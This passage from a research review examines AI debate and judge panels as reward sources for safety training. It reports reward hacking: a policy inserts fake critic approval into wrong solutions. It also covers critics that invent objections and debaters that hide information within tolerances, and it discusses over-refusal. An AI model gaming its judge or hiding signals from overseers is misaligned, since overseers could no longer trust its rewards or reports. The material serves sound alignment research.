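Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. They did not train any model. The stronger model defended its solution, and the weaker model judged it with or without the critic's arguments. The critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate as without the critic. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

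In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solutions less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, instead describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

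Training could make a critic better at finding errors or merely better at persuading. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers and found that the judge became more accurate. They had debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers.

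### Debate against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that question at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the AIME mathematics competition, and the judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used answer keys only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

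The same policy played both solver and critic. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was one minus that share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
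| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True rewards | Program compares the answer with the key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the single-player and true rewards. The comparison used three single-player runs, four debate runs and one run with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

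The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without answer keys cannot tell when to stop training. In the single-player runs, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers also tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

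where TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all of them along with 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 73 per cent, but its MCC is only 0.27. The judge's MCC fell steadily in single-player training and remained stable for much longer with debate.

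The critic may not fully explain this. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. A single-player run at the same pace would separate the two effects.

Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable with a single player, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable when the solver could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

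### Eight verdicts from one judge

The single-player runs also averaged eight verdicts per solution, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge. As the first section explained, repeated verdicts from one judge reduce noise but not bias. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong solution 90 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 with either one verdict or eight, but averaging eight reduces the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.11. The policy then receives a more consistent reward for that kind of wrong solution, which can make the judge's bias easier to learn.

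The single-player policy learned to add comments to its solutions that imitated approval from the critic or the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. During this training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One accepted solution was to a problem about nine letters that arrive in order on top of a pile, from which a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy counted the 2⁷ = 128 sets of letters from 1 to 7 that could remain, and assumed that letter 9 arrives next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, so the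 correct total is 704. The solution also included a passage in which the critic, called "Bob", found no flaws, although single-player training has no critic.

Tricks like this work on any problem. Rewards on training problems and on new ones differed much less when the judge supplied them than when they were true rewards. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that mistakes about the form of an answer carry over to new questions.

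Changing the judge's task did not solve the problem either. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one than when it judged each solution separately. Dividing the solution into short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

### A critic that exploits the judge

Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, correct and incorrect solutions earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

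Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The limit made training stable, but it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. With the 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

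Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions did not keep it honest. After training, it behaved like a critic told to present the strongest case against every solution, and both raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem along with genuine gaps in the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because they intend to keep only the solver's first answer after deployment. That is reasonable as long as the judge can reject the lies. In a separate experiment, a critic trained with answer keys learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

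Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, using either a weaker model or the same model as the judge. With the weaker judge, the solver's accuracy rose more with debate than with a single player. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

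The solver's accuracy can rise even while the judge is failing. Suppose 80 per cent of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of the right ones and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 28 per cent of the time, but a right solution receives five times the reward of a wrong one on average. Training can continue to improve the solver until that difference disappears.

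Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the other team's easier problems. The untrained model could already solve and judge most of these, so the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to leave room for improvement. The limit could explain some of the rise in accuracy, since the model may have learned to work within it. It does not explain the critic's behaviour, because the DeepMind critic also took over on harder problems when its critiques had no word limit.

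The team that ran the concurrent experiment attributed the deterioration to a critic that is always rewarded for rejection and always speaks last. The stable DeepMind debates had both features, so these are not enough to cause it. The length of the critiques is a more likely cause, since 768 tokens allow several hundred words. The strength of the judge also matters, since the stronger judge in the concurrent experiment deteriorated more slowly and the DeepMind team's weakened judge was easily swayed by invented quotations. Repeating the concurrent experiment with 100-word critiques would test the effect of length directly.

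It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than a single player. In another experiment they cite, which selected the best of several outputs as a substitute for training, a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

Replacing the AI judge with people would not remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. Whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit, these techniques moved verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers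 kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. The selection also means that some of the same debates can mislead both people and AI judges, which would make human verdicts less useful as an independent check.

### Winning honestly with another aim

A debater that never says anything false can still mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can choose the ones that also serve another purpose. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could prove it while selecting evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody has asked the judge to assess.

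They prove a version of this for a theoretical protocol that works through a long computation one bit at a time. At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the critic can challenge a report that is off by more than a set tolerance. The debater can add a small amount Δ to every report if some hidden fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false. Each report stays within the tolerance, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over T steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off.

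Coin tosses work the same way. Ten tosses are too few to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 tosses, the first gives about 5,100 heads and the second about 4,900, a difference of four standard deviations. The theorem that protects the debater's chance of winning applies only to shifts smaller than 1/2,400, so a debate would typically need on the order of a million steps to reveal most of a yes-or-no fact in this way. The bridge example doesn't need a debate that long, but the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary arguments.

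As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the critic challenge the average deviation over the last N steps, with a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A debater whose steady shift is large enough for this check to detect wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least three in five. The check gives the judge more work. It also detects only steady shifts, so a debater that varied the direction in a prearranged pattern might evade it.

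Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose discarding the debate after training, which answers part of this objection because users never read the critic's arguments. The solver's first answer could still serve another aim, since the judge checks only whether it is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also acknowledge that debate fails if the two models collude, which they hope to prevent by starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude.

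### Two agents trained to cooperate on safety

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two agents directly on safety, but they cooperate rather than debate. A responding agent drafts an answer. A feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal or as satisfactory. If it finds a problem, it writes advice and the responding agent revises the draft. Both agents started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both remain in use after training.

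A separate AI judge labels each draft. The responding agent earns 1 if the judge finds the draft neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

α · (improvement × correct label) + λ · (correct label) + γ · (valid format).

The improvement is the revised draft's reward minus the original's. For example, the improvement is 1 if the first draft refuses a harmless request, the feedback agent labels it correctly, and the revision answers the request. "Correct label" is 1 if the feedback agent's labels match the judge's and 0 otherwise, and "valid format" is also 1 or 0. The first stage of training updates only the feedback agent. The second stage trains both agents and sets λ to zero.

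Zhang and colleagues intend the improvement term to penalise advice that makes a draft worse, but the formula cancels this penalty. Only a satisfactory draft can lose reward in revision. Such a draft is revised only if the feedback agent labels it wrongly, and the formula then multiplies the loss by zero. In the second stage, a false alarm about a good draft therefore carries no penalty for the feedback agent. This may help explain why it intervened on 43 per cent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench after both stages, compared with 30 per cent after the first stage alone.

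The final answers were nevertheless much better on both kinds of error:

| Method | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Before training, with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Responding agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Responding agent trained alone, with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
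| Both agents, trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The first column averages three benchmarks and the second averages two. The safety filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces anything it flags with a refusal, so it reduces unsafe answers but increases over-refusal. Training the responding agent alone produced most of the reduction in over-refusal, and the feedback agent's main contribution was to cut unsafe answers from 12.2 to 3.7 per cent. Detailed advice also mattered, because when the researchers replaced it with a standard sentence based on the judge's own labels, the untrained responding agent still refused 16.6 per cent of harmless prompts.

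The judge labels only the drafts and never sees the feedback, so this method does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Both agents get more reward when a draft satisfies the judge, even if the judge is wrong. A debate critic gets more reward for exposing a bad answer that the judge would have accepted. Cooperation removes that incentive, along with the critic's incentive to invent objections.

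### Moving debate from mathematics to safety

The evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking comes from mathematics tasks. Lin and colleagues showed that debate can bring a small model's safety verdicts closer to human labels, but they did not use those verdicts to train a policy. They also warned that debates guided by their five safety questions could miss a new kind of harm that the questions don't cover.

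Debate may work less well for safety than for mathematics. A judge can recalculate a disputed step in a mathematical argument, but almost any useful answer carries some conceivable risk, and there may be no calculation that shows whether the risk is serious. A critic rewarded for every rejection would always have an incentive to exaggerate the risk. If the judge believed the critic too often, the policy would learn to refuse requests it should answer.

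The judge would have to decide whether an output is the right response to the request, not only whether it is safe. If the judge considers only safety, a refusal is almost impossible to attack, so the policy can win by refusing everything. The broader question lets the critic attack unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers. A developer would also need human-labelled examples of unnecessary refusals and dangerous answers, taken from the policy's current outputs, to check during training whether the critic is exposing problems the judge missed or adding false alarms.

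## Reports of panels in use

Research teams and developers already use panels to label safety data and to measure how safe a model is. Safety judgements rarely have a known correct answer, so these teams often report how much their judges agree rather than how accurate they are. Agreement can be high because judges share an error, or low because they define harm differently.

### What kappa measures

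Two judges that rarely flag anything will agree on most outputs, even if they flag at random. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible, which is the same formula Goel and colleagues' similarity measure uses. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each flagged outputs at random at its own overall rate.

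Suppose two judges each flag 10 per cent of outputs and agree on 90 per cent. By chance they would both flag 1 per cent and both pass 81 per cent, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. If each flagged half of the outputs, the same 90 per cent agreement would give a κ of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends κ to larger panels by averaging agreement over all pairs of judges.

Neither kappa uses an answer key, so neither can show whether the verdicts the judges agree on are correct. Two copies of one model would have a kappa of 1 even if both approved most of the dangerous outputs.

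### Judges with different definitions of harm

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, used seven judges to label 563,216 prompt-response pairs for training a small safety classifier. The judges' agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.23), and their disagreement was systematic. One judge, StrongReject, measures how far a response complies with the request, while another, Meta's Llama Guard classifier, checks the response against a list of harms.

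The judges' instructions seem to have affected their agreement more than the underlying model did. StrongReject and another judge both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with different instructions, and their κ was 0.03. Two judges that ran on different models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a κ of 0.67. StrongReject produces a graded score, so the cut-off for turning it into a yes or no may partly explain the low κ.

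When seven judges define harm differently, a majority vote averages out their mistakes but also creates a new definition, under which a response is harmful if it meets at least four of the judges' seven definitions. Adding or removing a judge then changes what the label means.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports even less agreement. It used three judges, with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, to test a patch that restores safety in fine-tuned models. The judges were unanimous on 22.4 per cent of 275,966 responses, less than the 25 per cent expected from three coin tosses. The largest and smallest judges agreed on only 36.2 per cent.

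Han and Takahashi treat these rates as a sign of difficult items. Difficulty alone should not push agreement below the level expected from coin tosses, so the judges probably tended towards opposite verdicts. The published rates also imply that, on about 6 per cent of responses, no two judges agreed. That is impossible with two labels, which suggests that some of the judges' replies used neither.

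### A low kappa from six disagreements

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, had three judges assess 200 responses in each of several scenarios. Mean agreement between pairs of judges (κ) was 0.84 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, 0.72 for prompts that gave the model a different persona, and 0.44 for conversations in which the user pressed the model to agree.

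The judges disagreed on only 6 of the 200 responses, although the last figure suggests a poor panel. Unsafe responses were so rare that these few disagreements determined the result. The published figures fit a panel in which Llama Guard 3 flagged five responses and the other two judges flagged three and two. In such a panel, the mean κ would have risen from 0.44 to 0.57 if Llama Guard had also flagged the one response that both other judges flagged without it. A developer should therefore publish the number of flags along with κ.

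In another scenario, every pair of judges had a κ of exactly 1. *Latent Safety Probes* calls this result degenerate and does not count it as evidence of independent agreement, because the judges may share errors. The researchers had planned to check the panel against human labels in the scenario with the low κ, but they withdrew those results because they could not recover the completed labels.

### A panel checked against people

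*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared its panel with human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 scored models' reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and the researchers averaged the two scores for each principle. Three people scored 80 of the same texts. A score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe.

| Pairs compared | κ for reasoning | κ for final answers |
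|---|---|---|
| The two judges | 0.717 | 0.748 |
| A judge and a person | 0.708 | 0.741 |
| Two people | 0.623 | 0.683 |

The judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. This is better evidence than agreement between judges, but it comes from only 80 texts, which the researchers chose to represent each kind of safety failure. Unsafe texts are much rarer in ordinary use than in this sample, so the same judges could have a different kappa there.

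*Chain of Risk* also reports a separate experiment in which the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it safer. The setting with the best safety scores produced repetitive or off-topic text. Gemini was the only judge, and the researchers suspect it passed the text because it contained nothing harmful. A policy trained only on safety verdicts could learn to produce such text. A second judge with the same instructions would probably pass it too, so agreement figures would not reveal the problem.

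### Ties, missing votes and contested outputs

These teams combine their judges' verdicts in different ways:

| Panel | If a reply is missing or unusable | If the verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, seven judges | Leave that judge out | Label the response harmful only if more than half of the remaining judges flag it |
| Han and Takahashi, three judges | Use the remaining votes, even if there is only one | Follow the majority, or the largest judge in a tie |
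| *Chain of Risk*, two judges | Reject the reply or ask again | Average the scores and require at least 4 for "unsafe" |

How a panel handles missing votes and combines scores can change its threshold. Jeon and colleagues use seven judges, and a harmful label requires four flags when all of them vote. If one judge fails to vote, the label still requires four flags, so the missing vote counts as a pass. If two fail to vote, three flags are enough. In *Chain of Risk*, a text with scores of 5 and 3 is labelled unsafe, but one with scores of 4 and 3 is not.

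Missing votes can also reduce a panel to a single judge. Han and Takahashi audited 240 responses from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and found that 35 of the labels were based on only one valid vote. The share of responses without a label was below 0.01 per cent, but only because the rule almost always produces a label, even when votes are missing.

Han and Takahashi also applied several rules to the same responses. The table shows how many percentage points their patch appeared to add to the average safety score of two groups of models. The single-judge and unanimous rows leave out three of the 12 models.

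| Source of the label | Llama-3.2-1B models | Qwen3-1.7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Safe if any judge says so | +26.6 | +23.4 |
| Largest judge alone | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Middle judge alone | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Smallest judge alone | −0.1 | −22.0 |
| Unanimous verdicts only | +14.6 | +2.1 |

The patch looks useless, modestly helpful or very effective depending on the rule used to combine the panel's verdicts. Using only unanimous verdicts doesn't solve the problem. An outside AI judge agreed with 90.5 per cent of the panel's unanimous verdicts on HarmBench, but with only 11 of 28 on a set of cybersecurity requests. The outside judge may have been wrong, but unanimity was not a reliable sign that a case was easy.

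### Discarding the middle of the vote

Jeon and colleagues also tried training their classifier on clearer labels. They kept responses that none of the seven judges flagged or that at least five flagged, and discarded the rest, which made up 45 per cent of the data. This raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.23 to about 0.81. The rise is not evidence of better labels, because the researchers selected the data for agreement.

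The filter is also stricter with safe responses than with harmful ones. It discards a safe response if a single judge flags it, but can keep a harmful one that two judges passed. It discards all responses with one, two or three flags, which a majority vote would call safe. These are the safe responses that look most like harmful ones, and a classifier needs such examples to avoid false alarms.

Jeon and colleagues tested two sizes of classifier on responses about which the judges strongly agreed:

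| Classifier and training data | Harmful responses missed | Share of flags that were wrong | Chance of ranking a harmful response above a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, all data | 25.0% | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 400 million parameters, filtered data | 10.4% | 9.6% | 98.4% |
| 150 million parameters, all data | 31.2% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 150 million parameters, filtered data | 19.0% | 10.0% | 97.8% |

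Filtering reduced misses but increased false alarms, and the classifiers became slightly worse at ranking responses. It therefore mainly lowered the threshold for flagging, which a developer could do without discarding any data. Reinforcement learning depends on how outputs rank against one another, so this filter would probably not improve a reward. The test also excluded contested responses, where losing training examples might matter most.

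The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a way to keep contested items. The team split its labelled data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportion of safe examples to make one strict and the other permissive. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team gave a third label, "controversial", to items on which the two classifiers disagreed.

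Users of the finished classifier can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one set of prompts, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on a set from OpenAI. The datasets were evidently labelled with different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and the "controversial" label lets the developer choose between them. However, both classifiers in a pair learned from the same data, so the label marks borderline items but not errors that both classifiers make.

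### What developers disclose about their rewards

OpenAI described an early way of dividing up a safety judgement in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). The method breaks a policy document into yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or judgemental language. Rules then rank combinations of answers. For a request that the model should refuse, a short apology that says the model can't help might earn 7 points, minus one for each undesirable quality, while a response with forbidden content earns 1. OpenAI fitted a weight for each question to these rankings and combined the weighted score with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

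This method splits the judgement by question rather than by judge. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* similarly drew on 16 principles, and Google DeepMind's debate experiments averaged eight verdicts from one model. None of these methods adds a judge with different blind spots.

For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

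reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0 earns nothing, whereas an average would give it 0.5. A safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0 would also earn nothing, so the helpfulness model gives credit for clear refusals and safe alternatives.

Because the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, a safety score of 0 makes the reward 0. But if the safety model mistakenly gives the dangerous answer a 1, the helpfulness model can't correct the error, and that answer earns the highest possible reward. OpenAI's description of the reward mentions one model for each score and no second safety judge.

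The Qwen team used several models, but only to label data. Different versions of Qwen voted on whether texts were safe, and the combined labels scored above 0.9 out of 1 against a human-labelled sample. In describing this step, the team names two of the models but doesn't give the number of voters or the exact voting rule. All the voters it mentions come from one family, so they may make the same errors. The team trained Qwen3Guard on the labels and then used it as a source of reward.

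*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward with five parts. Two of them, for safety and for compliance with sensitive requests, come from the Qwen3Guard classifier, so one mistake by Qwen3Guard can affect both. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a weighted sum of scores for specific behaviours, drawn from a list of 329. The model being trained scores the behaviours and also ranks the responses used to fit the weights, so a bias can enter at both stages.

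### Whether the combined reward made models safer

To show that a panel made a model safer, a developer would have to train one policy with the panel and another with a single judge, keeping everything else the same. OpenAI instead compared two methods of safety training. It trained two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with the product reward and one with the older method of rewarding correct refusals. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the product reward was safer when a request could serve both harmless and harmful ends, and about as safe on other requests. The two versions also learned from different example answers, so the result supports the method as a whole rather than the multiplication of scores specifically.

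*SAVeR²* (2026) tested the combining rule more directly. Its safety reward is the sum of four scores, and the weights of three of them (consistency, usefulness and lack of malice) can be adjusted. Equal weights for these three gave the best results on two sets of adversarial prompts, while giving one of them four times the weight of the other two made training less stable and the final model less safe. This shows that weights can affect safety, but because the scores measure different qualities, it doesn't show whether several agents judging the same quality would do better than one.
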